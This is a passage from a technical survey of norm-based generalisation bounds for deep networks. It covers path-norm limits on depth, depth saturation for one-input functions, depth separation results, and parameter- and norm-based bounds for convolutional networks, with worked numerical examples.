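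The construction needs a unit that takes a maximum, as in max-pooling. With ordinary ReLUs, an output row of length 1 would have to divide its weight among the coordinates and lose the factor √h again. The theorem therefore rules out a size-free bound for general activations, but its proof does not cover networks that use only ReLUs. Sellke cites it as evidence that dependence on *depth* is unavoidable, although the theorem's factor concerns width.

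Adding a single Frobenius norm is enough to remove the width. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, limit the Frobenius norm of the first layer to N and the product of the other layers' spectral norms to S. For inputs of length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is then at most ε if

n ≥ (SN/ε)^(c · S²N²/ε²)

for some constant c. Neither depth nor width appears, and the activations can be any functions with limited slope that map zero to zero. But for SN = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required number of examples is already 10^(100c).

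The proof extends the rank-one idea. Limiting a matrix's Frobenius norm limits how many large singular values it can have, so a matrix of rank about S²N²/ε² can approximate the first layer. The rest of the network is then a function of that many variables, and a grid in that many dimensions has exponentially many points. Magen and Shamir also prove that exponentially many examples are necessary if what follows the first matrix can be any function with limited slope. A better bound would therefore have to use more of the structure of the upper layers.

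They found another difference from linear predictors. Centring a class of linear predictors on a far-off vector instead of zero does not change its complexity, but for matrices followed by a general function, centring the class on a nonzero reference matrix can make any size-free bound impossible, even if that matrix has a small spectral norm. In their construction, the reference matrix turns the i-th example into a code for the number i. A small change to the matrix adds a complete list of labels to every example, and the function that follows looks up the i-th entry. Matrices within distance 1 of the reference can therefore shatter any number of points, provided the dimensions are large enough.

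A closely related problem, in which a convex loss is applied to the matrix's output, also lacks uniform bounds, but stochastic gradient descent still learns it from a number of examples that does not depend on the dimensions. So the lack of a uniform bound does not imply that learning fails.

### What the lower bounds leave open

A bound that uses only the norms of a network's layers must contain the product of those norms. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a network that multiplies a single input by one weight per layer. If every weight is 2, the output at depth 20 is about a million times the input, and the signed sum in the Rademacher complexity grows by the same factor.

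Nong and Ledent object that such examples mainly show how large the outputs can become and little about how complex the class is. The objection is strong for classification, because this network can only label an input by its sign or by the opposite sign, however large the weights are. A loss between 0 and 1 also limits the effect of very large outputs, whereas the lower bound concerns the outputs themselves or a loss that grows with them. Nong and Ledent point out that these lower bounds do not settle what happens when the spectral norms stay near 1 or the loss is bounded.

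They use a bounded loss to prove a bound in which any product of norms appears only inside logarithms. For a network with L layers and K non-zero weights, trained on n examples, the generalisation gap is at most of order √(L · K/n), plus smaller terms. Counting only the non-zero weights improves on counting all of them, but the main term is still 1.4 for a ten-layer network with 10,000 non-zero weights and 50,000 examples. They acknowledge that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks.

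The constructions above do not show that an explicit factor of √L is necessary. For Frobenius norms, the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues is of order MB/√n, and their upper bound at the same rate in n is √L times as large. Sellke's theorem narrows this gap for many networks, but not for those whose matrices are nearly rank one.

### Networks that stay close to their initial weights

Another way to reduce the dependence on depth is to consider only the weights that gradient descent reaches. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, do this for very wide networks, in which training hardly moves the weights in relation to their initial size. In that region the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so the bound resembles the one for linear predictors:

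Rad ≲ √(F/n)

up to logarithms. F limits the squared distance of the weights from a reference network near the initial weights. The formula has no explicit L. The earlier bound that Li and colleagues improve on contained a factor of L^(3/2), or 32 at depth 10, among other terms.

Depth returns through F. To bound F, Li and colleagues assume that a linear classifier can separate the data with margin γ when its features are the derivatives of the initial network's output with respect to the weights. This is separability by the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Under this assumption, F is of order L²/γ², again up to logarithms. Their final bound on the expected loss, averaged over the training steps, is of order

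L⁶/(nγ²)

The bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and it grows polynomially with the depth L, whereas a comparable earlier result for smooth activations grew exponentially. But L⁶ is a million at depth 10, so even with γ = 1 it takes about a million examples for the bound to fall to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem also requires inputs of length 1, fixed output weights and an initialisation in which the two halves of the last hidden layer cancel each other. Li and colleagues regard the last condition as a convenience. The required width is a more serious restriction. It must be at least of order n³L¹⁶, which is 10²⁵ units per layer for 1,000 examples and ten hidden layers. Their experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, far below the required width, and found a test error of about 0.15 · d²/n on an artificial dataset. This result agrees with the predicted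 dependence on n and d but does not test the dependence on depth.

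## What a deep network can compute when its path norm is limited

A bound on the generalisation gap is of little use if no function in the class fits the data. This is not a problem when the path norm V is unlimited, because depth-2 networks of unlimited width can already approximate every continuous function, as Neyshabur and colleagues note. More layers can therefore help only by reducing the V needed for a given function. They never raise the smallest V needed, because an added layer can pass on each hidden unit's output with weight 1, and a second ReLU leaves that output unchanged. The remaining question is how far V falls as the depth grows.

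### Every function as a tree

In a deep network, many later units can use the output of the same earlier unit, but this sharing does not lower the path norm needed to compute a function. According to Theorem 9 of Neyshabur and colleagues, for every network of depth L, there is another with the same depth and path norm that computes the same function and in which each hidden unit feeds only one later unit. Such a network is a tree with the output at its root.

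The proof turns the network into a tree by copying hidden units. Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming weight of 3 and feeds two units in the next layer with weights 2 and −1, and these two units have output weights 1 and 4. The two paths have absolute products 3 · 2 · 1 = 6 and 3 · 1 · 4 = 12. We replace the unit with two copies that both have the incoming weight 3, one keeping only the outgoing weight 2 and the other only −1. Both later units receive the same input as before, and the two paths still have products 6 and 12. Repeating this for every hidden unit, from the output back towards the inputs, produces the tree. Each old path corresponds to exactly one new path with the same product, so V does not change.

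The tree can be much larger than the network, because it contains one copy of each unit for every path from that unit to the output. With five hidden layers of ten units each, the number of hidden units grows from 50 to 111,110.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smaller when later units share a hidden unit than when each has its own copy. Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer has an incoming weight vector of length 1 and 100 outgoing weights of 1. The outgoing weight vector has length 10, so with the best rescaling the unit adds 2 · 1 · 10 = 20 to the sum. A hundred separate copies, each with one outgoing weight of 1, would add 2 each, or 200 in total. The path norm is the same in both cases. Neyshabur and colleagues see this as a shortcoming of the path norm, since one expects the lower layers of a deep network to learn general features that many later units,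 or several tasks, can use.

### Building the class layer by layer

The deep variation spaces of Nakhleh and Nowak describe the same classes of functions without reference to a particular set of weights. The construction starts with a class B₁ of linear functions w·x + b in which w and b are limited in size. For a single input, both lie between −1 and 1. To get from B_{L−1} to B_L, one applies the ReLU to functions in B_{L−1} and forms all sums

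v₁σ(f₁) + … + v_Kσ(f_K), with |v₁| + … + |v_K| ≤ 1

for any number K, together with the limits of such sums. The norm of a function f at depth L is the smallest c for which f/c belongs to B_L.

For ReLU networks, this norm is the smallest path norm at which depth-L networks can compute f or approximate it arbitrarily closely, apart from a small difference in how the first layer is counted. The norm never exceeds V, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on V. For other activations, the construction uses the normalised versions σ_s described earlier.

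The Rademacher complexity of B_L has the familiar order √((L + log d)/n). Nakhleh and Nowak also bound the number of functions needed for every member of B_L to lie within a typical distance ε of one of them. The logarithm of that number is at most of order (L + log d)/ε². For the depth-2 class, it is at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), which is about ε^(−1.99) for 784 inputs. As ε shrinks, the logarithm therefore grows hardly any faster for the deep classes than for the shallow one.

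They also proved that minimising the training loss plus a multiple of the norm always has a solution that is a finite network. For n training examples, its last hidden layer needs at most n units, the one before it n², and so on back to the first. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) proved that n² units are enough in every hidden layer for weight decay. With 100 examples and depth 5, the limit for the first hidden layer is therefore 100 million units with this norm and 10,000 with weight decay. Nobody knows whether the larger number is necessary, but one would expect it from a norm that does not reward sharing.

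### With one input, depth gains at most a factor of two

For functions of a single input between −1 and 1, Nakhleh and Nowak proved that B_L contains B₂ and that every function in B_L is a function in B₂ multiplied by at most 2. They call this depth saturation. A network of depth 100 can therefore at most halve the norm that such a function has at depth 2.

The proof is based on the kinks of a piecewise linear function. At depth 2, each kink requires a unit, which adds the absolute change in slope there to the path norm. Let S be the sum of these absolute changes. Let A be the contribution of the first linear piece, which is the larger of its absolute slope and the absolute value at zero of the line that extends it. Define Z in the same way for the last piece. The depth-2 norm is at least S and at most A + S.

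A ReLU can increase S, because it creates new kinks where the function crosses zero. But it cannot increase the sum

I(f) = A + S + Z

To see this, suppose f crosses below zero with slope −a and comes back up with slope b. Somewhere below zero, its slope must change from −a to b, which contributes at least a + b to S. After the ReLU, the slope changes from −a to 0 and later from 0 to b, which contributes exactly a + b. If f is still negative at the right end of the interval, the ReLU creates a kink that no slope change already in S offsets, but it also makes the last piece flat at zero, and the decrease in Z makes up for the extra kink. The same holds for A at the left end.

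Every line in B₁ has A ≤ 1, Z ≤ 1 and S = 0, so I is at most 2. Sums whose absolute weights add up to at most one preserve this bound, so it holds in every layer. Since I bounds the depth-2 norm from above, the depth-2 norm is at most 2 for every function in B_L.

The factor of two is the best possible. The function 0.1σ(x + 1/2) − 0.9σ(x − 1/2) belongs to B₂. Applying a ReLU to it gives a function in B₃ whose slope is successively 0, 0.1, −0.8 and 0. The sizes of these changes in slope add up to 1.8, so its depth-2 norm is at least 1.8. Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 by α and 1 − α, with α close to zero, brings this lower bound as close to 2 as we like. Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that, with one input, layers beyond the third add nothing.

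### The sawtooth

A standard example of the power of depth, which Matus Telgarsky used in 2016, seems to contradict this result. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half:

T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2)

Each further application of T doubles the number of teeth, so applying T k times gives a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth, slopes of ±2^k and 2^k − 1 kinks between 0 and 1. A network of depth k + 1 computes this sawtooth with two units per hidden layer, whereas a depth-2 network needs a unit for every kink.

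V bounds the slope, so it must be at least 2^k. Depth saturation gives a much stronger lower bound. The slope changes by 2 · 2^k at each of the 2^k − 1 kinks, and V is at least half the sum of these changes, so V is at least (2^k − 1) · 2^k at any depth. The table compares this bound with the path norms of the two networks, computed with the all-ones pass.

| Compositions k | Hidden units, composed | V, composed | Hidden units, depth 2 | V, depth 2 | Lower bound on V at any depth |
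|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10,886 | 32 | 3,008 | 992 |
| 10 | 20 | 84.7 million | 1,024 | 3.1 million | 1.05 million |

The composed network uses far fewer units than the shallow network, but its path norm is larger. Each tent gets its falling slope of −2 by subtracting 4 from 2, whereas the path norm adds the two numbers.

The teeth also depend on the height of the tent. Dividing T by 8 reduces its path norm to 1, and V then stays at 1 however often we compose. But the output never exceeds 1/8, so each later tent receives inputs only from its rising half, where it multiplies them by 1/4. After ten compositions, the result is a single tent less than a millionth high.

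### Several inputs

When its inputs are restricted to a straight line, a network with many inputs becomes a network with one input. Nakhleh and Nowak use this to extend the result to any number of inputs. In the unit ball, a network's slope along any line through the centre can change by at most 2V in total, whatever the network's depth.

This rules out fast oscillations at small V. Suppose a function follows the wave cos(πmt) along such a line for t from −1 to 1, which is m full periods. Its slope changes by 4πm² in total, so V must be at least 2πm². For ten periods this lower bound is about 628, whereas a bound based only on the steepest slope would be 10π, or about 31.

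With two or more inputs, a third layer does let a network compute new functions. Because |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x), a depth-3 network can compute the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) with a path norm of 5. At depth 2, each unit creases the function along an entire line, but the pyramid's creases end at its base. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) showed that even infinitely wide depth-2 networks cannot represent such functions with a finite norm.

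The gap can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) shows that depth-3 networks can approximate certain functions of d inputs with a sum of squared weights polynomial in d, while depth-2 networks need a sum of at least 2^(c · d log d), for some constant c, to reach even a fixed accuracy. The proof starts from an earlier result that depth-2 networks need exponentially many units to approximate these functions. Randomly sampling units from any depth-2 network whose squared weights sum to R gives an approximation with a number of units proportional to R². If R were small, this approximation would need too few units to be consistent with the earlier result.

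Parkinson and colleagues showed that the gap also holds for learning. When the weights are penalised, a depth-2 learner needs exponentially many examples for some functions that a depth-3 learner can learn from polynomially many, and the reverse never happens.

The same gap exists for the path norm. The depth-3 networks have polynomially many units with weights of polynomial size, so the sum over all their paths is also polynomial. A depth-2 network with a small path norm could be rescaled to have a small sum of squared weights, so the path norm at depth 2 must be exponential.

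Almost nothing is known beyond depth 3. Neyshabur and colleagues asked in 2015 whether V can keep falling as layers are added, and warned that the question is related to old problems about the size of logical circuits. Nakhleh and Nowak show that if one further layer adds nothing to B_L, then no later layer does either, but they know of no function that is in B₄ but not in B₃. Ongie and Parhi report that, even with no limit on the weights, nobody knows of a continuous piecewise linear function that needs a fourth layer, and they cite a proof that three layers can compute every such function of up to eleven inputs.

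### Approximating smooth functions

A limit on V also restricts how well networks can approximate ordinary smooth functions. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, limit the product of the largest row sums, whose smallest value for a function equals its smallest path norm. Let r be the number of derivatives that the target functions have, with r = 1 for functions whose slope is at most 1. If d is larger than 2r, the error for the worst target function is at least of order

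(V²L)^(−r/(d − 2r))

however wide the network is.

The proof uses the Rademacher bound. It covers the input space with a grid of small bumps, each pointing up or down, so the number of possible targets is exponential in the number of bumps. To approximate all of these targets well, the networks would have to reproduce every pattern of bumps. The small Rademacher complexity that makes the class generalise also prevents it from containing so many clearly different functions, which limits what it can approximate.

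For r = 1 and ten inputs, the exponent is −1/8, so halving this minimum error requires a path norm 16 times as large, or 256 times as many layers. With 100 inputs, the path norm would have to grow by a factor of 2⁴⁹, about 560 trillion.

The worst smooth function has no structure that a network could use, though. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) considers targets that combine simple functions of a few variables each. It limits the product of Frobenius norms to K, which keeps V below K · √(d + 1). For general targets with 1,024 inputs and limited slope, its theorem gives an error of order K^(−1/11,777). If such a target combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on through ten levels, the error is of order K^(−1/60), because the rate depends on the two inputs of each step instead of all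 1,024. Networks with limited norms can therefore exploit this kind of structure. The rate is still slow, since K must grow by a factor of 2⁶⁰ to halve the error in this bound.

### Compounded scale, or the wrong measure?

Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many known advantages of depth come from compounding scale across layers, and that applying the nonlinearity repeatedly contributes much less. Counting units ignores scale, and the sum of squared weights reflects little of it. For the sawtooth with k = 10, the squared weights and biases of the composed network sum to about 385, and each further composition adds about 40. A depth-2 network needs a sum of at least 4.2 million for the same function. The deep network loses this advantage under the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path.

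This explanation is convincing for the sawtooth, but less so for the results of Parkinson and colleagues, to which Nakhleh and Nowak also apply it. Fast oscillations raise V in those examples, but only polynomially at depth 3, and the gap between depths 2 and 3 is still exponential when measured by V.

The path norm may also be the wrong measure for what trained networks do. Training usually penalises the sum of squared weights, and Ongie and Parhi show how differently that penalty ranks functions. For each function, they take the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth L can compute it, and divide by L. In a network without ReLUs, this value equals the sum of the singular values of the overall matrix, each raised to the power 2/L. At depth 20, it is 2.0 for a matrix that stretches a single direction by a factor of 1,000 and removes all others. It is 10 for a matrix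 that leaves ten directions unchanged and removes the rest, although a measure of scale would rank the first matrix higher.

For ReLU networks, they proved that the cost at very large depth is at least the number of independent directions in which the output can respond to small changes in the input. Arthur Jacot has conjectured that, for piecewise linear functions, the cost approaches the smallest number of intermediate variables through which the function can be computed. If so, weight decay in very deep networks favours functions that depend on few such variables and hardly penalises the functions' scale. Beyond depth 2, with at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions of cost 1 can have a cost above 1, whereas the average of two functions in B_L is always in B_L.

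A complexity measure that barely depends on scale may describe well which functions training tends to find, but the earlier shattering example shows that it cannot replace V in a uniform bound.

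## Convolutional networks: few connections, shared weights, large norms

The bounds so far allow each layer to be any matrix within a norm limit. Most image classifiers use convolutions, whose matrices are mostly zeros and repeat the same few weights many times. A bound for arbitrary matrices therefore covers many functions that a convolutional network cannot compute.

### A convolution as a matrix

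A convolution slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the inputs they cover and adds up the products. The filter (2, −1, 2) fits into a signal of eight numbers at six positions, so this convolution is a matrix with six rows:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
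| Output 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

An arbitrary matrix of this shape has 48 free weights. The convolution has 18 non-zero entries and only three free weights.

Each row has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the Frobenius norm is 3 · √6, or about 7.3. For a signal of 800 numbers, the same filter gives 798 rows and a Frobenius norm of about 84.7. The largest row sum of absolute values is 5 in both cases. The spectral norm is also at most 5, because the absolute values in every row and every column sum to at most 5.

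In a deep network, the increases in Frobenius norm multiply across layers. In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider networks in which each unit combines a separate pair of neighbouring outputs from the layer below. With 1,024 inputs and ten layers, the layers have 512, 256 and so on down to one position. Filter repetition alone multiplies the product of Frobenius norms by √(512 · 256 · … · 1), which is about 5.9 million.

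Bounds based on row sums avoid this. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, point out that the row-sum theorem of Golowich and colleagues does not depend on how often a network applies each filter. The same is true of Barron and Klusowski's bound, because V is at most the product of the largest row sums.

### One factor per channel

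A convolutional layer for images usually has many channels, each with its own filter and grid of outputs. With 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, a layer has 100,352 units. The units in a channel share their incoming weights. If we rescaled only one of these units, the network would still compute the same function, but the layer would no longer be a convolution.

For the rescaled network to remain convolutional, we must use the same factor at every position of a channel. We multiply the channel's filter and bias by c > 0 and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by c. This also works with max-pooling between the two layers, because max(cz, cz′) = c max(z, z′). The layer therefore has 512 free factors instead of 100,352.

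Normalising the network scales each unit u by 1/V_u, where V_u is the unit's value in the all-ones pass. If the network does not pad its images, all positions of a channel have the same value in this pass, so the normalised network is still convolutional. Many networks pad their images with zeros to keep the grid from shrinking. Units near the edge then have smaller values and need different factors, so the normalised weights vary with position. Barron and Klusowski's bound still holds because it allows different weights at every position. For the same reason, weight sharing does not improve the bound.

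### Why the path norm is large at random initialisation

V does not grow with the number of positions, but it grows quickly with the number of inputs to each unit. A common rule, which Kaiming He and colleagues proposed in 2015, draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to a unit. A 3 by 3 filter that covers 512 channels has m = 3 · 3 · 512 = 4,608 weights, so their standard deviation is √(2/4,608) = 1/48.

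The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times its standard deviation. Each weight therefore has an average absolute value of 0.0166, and the 4,608 absolute weights sum to about 77. In general, the expected sum is

m · √(2/m) · √(2/π) = 2√(m/π)

The sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 across units, so each such layer multiplies the values in the all-ones pass by about 77. Ten such layers multiply V by about 7 · 10¹⁸.

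The path norm grows like this because it adds absolute values, which cannot cancel. In an ordinary forward pass, positive and negative weights largely cancel. The average squared input to a unit is m · 2/m = 2 times the average squared output of the layer below, and the ReLU halves this, so the signal keeps its size from layer to layer.

Rescaling cannot help, because it leaves V unchanged. Dividing every weight by 77 would not help either in a network without biases, because the margins would shrink by the same factor as V. To reduce V relative to the margins, training would have to change the pattern of the weights, for example by concentrating them on a few connections.

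### Counting parameters, with the norms inside a logarithm

A convolutional layer has few weights for its size, which makes it attractive to count them. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, combine such a count with the distance that training moves the weights. For each layer, they take the spectral norm of the difference between the trained and the initial matrix, and they write β for the sum over all layers. In their basic setting, inputs have length at most 1 and every initial matrix has spectral norm 1. For margin threshold γ and β of at least 5, the generalisation gap is at most of order

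√(P · (β + log(1/γ))/n)

where P is the number of trainable weights and each filter weight counts once. The formula contains neither the number of pixels nor the size of the hidden grids.

The proof approximates every network by a member of a finite list. A small change to one layer changes the output by at most the size of the change times the product of the other layers' spectral norms. If training moves layer i by βᵢ, that product is at most (1 + β₁) · … · (1 + β_L), which is at most e^β. A grid over the weights therefore needs a spacing of about ε/e^β to approximate all outputs to within ε, and in P dimensions it has roughly (e^β/ε)^P points. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, about P · (β + log(1/ε)), which turns the product over layers into a sum, as in the exponential peeling argument.

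Long and Sedghi compare their bound with that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for a network whose layers initially pass on their input unchanged and whose weights then all increase by the same amount. If the network has ten layers with 64 channels, 3 by 3 filters and 32 by 32 grids, and the increase doubles each layer's spectral norm from 1 to 2, then P = 368,640 and β = 10. For n = 50,000 and γ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of the new bound is 8.6, which is still vacuous but far smaller than the older bound's 200,000 or so.

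They also trained a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with varying numbers of channels. The generalisation gap stayed almost flat as P increased, while β tended to fall. Across the runs, larger values of P · β went with larger gaps. This agrees with the direction of the theorem's bound but does not test the bound's size, because the theorem leaves the constant unspecified.

*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) limits how much each layer can stretch differences between its inputs, rather than how far the layer is from its initialisation. Its bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and the product of these limits appears only inside a logarithm. The bound has smaller constants and covers residual networks, and later experiments use it as the standard parameter-counting bound.

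### Counting each filter once

The 2019 bound of Ledent and colleagues has no explicit parameter count. It adapts the method of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, whose bound contains the sum of the row lengths of the full matrix, or of its difference from a reference matrix. In the example above, with zero as the reference, this sum is 6 · 3 = 18 for a signal of eight numbers and 798 · 3 = 2,394 for a signal of 800. The 2019 bound instead uses the length of the filter, which is 3 in both cases.

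For one convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer, the gap is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

(T₁^(2/3) + T₂^(2/3))^(3/2)/√n

with

T₁ = b₀ · a₁ · √w · a/γ and T₂ = b₁ · a₂/γ

Here b₀ is the largest length of a single image patch, a₁ is the sum of the distances that the filters have moved from their initial values, and w is the number of positions after pooling. For the last matrix, a is the largest row length and a₂ is the Frobenius distance from initialisation. The length of the hidden layer's output is at most b₁. If b₀ · a₁/b₁ is larger, T₁ takes that value instead. The number of positions enters only through its square root, and pooling reduces that number.

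In deeper networks, the terms also contain products of the spectral norms of the full matrices. Long and Sedghi's bound has no such products outside the logarithm, but it keeps the factor √P. Ledent and colleagues' bound goes to zero as the weights approach their initial values, and they argue that norms are therefore preferable when the weights stay close to those values. The main term in Long and Sedghi's theorem also vanishes with β, since a separate case for β below 5 makes it of order (β/γ) · √(P/n). The advantage of the norm-based bound is thus that it does not multiply the distance by √P.

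### Few connections without weight sharing

Galanti and colleagues asked whether convolutional networks need shared weights in order to generalise. Their bound depends only on the small number of connections into each unit, and it stays the same if every position has its own filter, provided the filters have the same norm. It extends the exponential peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues. For a convolutional network, Corollary 3.3 states that

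Rad ≤ (ρ/n) · (1 + √(2L log(2k))) · √(k₁ · … · k_L · E)

where ρ is the product of the filters' Frobenius norms, k_ℓ is the number of positions that a filter in layer ℓ covers, and k is the largest of these numbers. A pixel of a colour image is a vector of three numbers. E is the sum, over the training images, of the squared length of the vector at one pixel, for whichever pixel makes this sum largest.

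The factors k_ℓ come from the peeling step. A unit takes its inputs from k_ℓ positions, and the squared length of their combined signed sum is the sum of k_ℓ squared lengths. The proof bounds this sum by k_ℓ times its largest term and continues with that one position. Each layer therefore contributes a factor √k_ℓ, but only a single pixel is left at the end instead of the whole image.

Nong and Ledent object that this bound grows exponentially with depth through a factor k^L, where they define k as the largest number of active connections into a unit. The original theorem only partly supports this objection, because the product of the k_ℓ is under a square root. The bound on the gap therefore grows like k^(L/2), and only the number of examples needed grows like k^L. Also, k counts positions but not channels, which enter through the Frobenius norms, so k is 9 for the filter with 4,608 weights.

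The small size of the single pixel can also cancel the factor. In the network with 1,024 inputs and no overlap, the product of the k_ℓ is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If all pixels are about equally large, each has about 1/1,024 of the squared length of the image, so the two numbers cancel. The cancellation is only partial when filters overlap. Ten layers of 3 by 3 filters give a product of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, but a 32 by 32 image has only 1,024 pixels, so a factor of √(9¹⁰/1,024), about 1,800, remains. For ordinary convolutional networks, the factor therefore still grows exponentially, though more slowly than the objection suggests.

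The random initialisation from above shows how the norms compare for a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, 3 by 3 filters and a 14 by 14 grid. Each filter has length √2, so the 512 filters together have a Frobenius norm of √1,024 = 32. The full matrix repeats them at 196 positions, which multiplies the norm by √196 = 14. The spectral norm is a standard estimate for random matrices.

| Factor for each layer | Value | How the bound measures the input |
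|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the full matrix | 448 | Length of the whole image |
| Frobenius norm of the filters, times √9 | 96 | Length of one pixel's vector |
| Row sum, as in the path norm | 77 | Largest single coordinate |
| Spectral norm of the full matrix | 2.8 | Length of the image or of a patch |

Using the filters instead of the full matrix makes the factor much smaller, but it is still slightly larger than the path norm's. Only the spectral norm is moderate, and even its product over ten layers is about 33,000.

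Galanti and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two classes of synthetic images similar to those of CIFAR-10. They fixed the filter norm of every layer but the last at a small value, such as 0.1, and applied weight decay to the last layer. For a five-layer network with 246,886 weights, ρ/√n fell below 1 with more than 10,000 training examples. At n = 10,000, √(P/n) is about 5, where P is the number of weights. They describe their bounds as almost non-vacuous on such problems.

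But ρ/√n is only one part of the bound. The network has four layers of 3 by 3 filters, and its last layer covers 25 positions, so the k_ℓ contribute a factor of √(9⁴ · 25) = 405. The depth contributes a further factor of 7.3. If the pixel vectors have length 1, the main term of the theorem is almost 3,000 times the quantity in the experiment. The result shows that ρ can stay small as the training set grows, but not that the theorem gives a useful guarantee for this network.

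### Low rank and approximate sparsity

The filters of a trained layer may contain less information than their number of weights suggests. We can write the filters of a layer as a matrix with one row for each of the U output channels and one column for each of the D weights in a filter. If this matrix has rank r, about (U + D) · r numbers determine it, instead of U · D. In their 2025 paper, Ledent and colleagues prove a bound for convolutional networks of order

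√((L/n) · sum over layers of (U + D) · r)

up to logarithms. For the layer with 512 filters of 4,608 weights, a rank of 50 reduces the count from 2.36 million to 256,000. Above a rank of about 460, the new count exceeds the old one.

Trained weight matrices rarely have exactly low rank, so the general theorem splits each matrix into two parts. The part with the large singular values has low rank, and the proof counts its parameters. The remainder has many small singular values, and the proof bounds it through its norm. A number p between 0 and 2 sets the balance between parameter counting and norms. If all layers use the same p, the bound on the gap contains the product of the layers' spectral norms raised to the power p/(p + 2). This power is 0 at p = 0, where the product appears only in logarithms, and 1/3 at p = 1. One can choose p separately for each layer after training.

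Nong and Ledent apply the same idea to single weights. The proof counts the few large weights and bounds the many small ones through their norm. With the same p in every layer, now between 0 and 1, their bound for convolutional networks is of order

√(L/n) · γ^(−p/(p+2)) · (sum over layers of S_ℓ^(2p/(3p+2)))^((3p+2)/(2p+4))

S_ℓ = B · W_ℓ · ‖A_ℓ‖_p · (product of the other layers' spectral norms)

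where B is the largest length of an input image. To obtain ‖A_ℓ‖_p, one raises the absolute filter weights to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. As p approaches zero, the sum of the powers approaches the number K of non-zero weights, and the expression turns into the √(L · K/n) already described.

For p above zero, the bound also depends on the size of the layer through W_ℓ = U · √(D · w), where w is the number of positions after pooling. For the layer with 512 filters on a 14 by 14 grid, W_ℓ is about 490,000. The bound contains only a small power of W_ℓ, which contributes a factor of 14 at p = 0.5 but 79 at p = 1.

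Sparsity and low rank complement each other, since a layer can have one without the other. A layer of 512 filters with ten non-zero weights each has only 5,120 non-zero weights, but its rank can still be 512. If all the filters are multiples of a single one, the rank is 1, but all 2.36 million weights may be non-zero. Channel-wise rescaling changes neither count, because multiplying a row or column by a positive number preserves the rank and the positions of the zeros. For p above zero, the norms do depend on the scaling, and one can evaluate the bound on whichever rescaled version gives the smallest value.

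Both papers report experiments on CIFAR-10 using networks with three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones. Ledent and colleagues varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000 and constrained the spectral norms during training. For moderate fixed values of p, their bounds grew in proportion to the width up to about 300, stayed roughly level up to about 700, as the test error did, and then grew again. The parameter-counting bound of Graf and colleagues grew steadily throughout.

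When Ledent and colleagues optimised p for each layer, the convolutional layers often ended up at p = 0, which means pure parameter counting. They explain that convolutional layers have few parameters, and that their full matrices have larger spectral norms because the filters apply to many overlapping patches. So the norm-based part of the bound, which should reward small weights, contributed least in the convolutional layers.

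Nong and Ledent used 64, 128 and 256 channels in the convolutional layers and widths of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 in the other layers. They added a penalty with p = 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.001 to encourage sparse weights. Their bound and the low-rank bound were both much smaller than Graf and colleagues' bound and grew more slowly with width.

These comparisons use only the main terms of the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, which are large. In the fully connected version of Ledent and colleagues' theorem, the omitted factors include a constant of at least 480 and the logarithm of n, whose product exceeds 5,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The experiments therefore show how the bounds change with width, but not how close they are to the true generalisation gap.

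### Measured activations in place of worst cases

Part of the product of spectral norms comes from a pessimistic estimate. When the proof approximates layer ℓ, the output error depends on the size of that layer's inputs and on how much the later layers can amplify the error. Without looking at the data, one can only bound the size of the inputs by B times the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. Actual activations are usually much smaller, because no image is stretched as much as possible by every layer.

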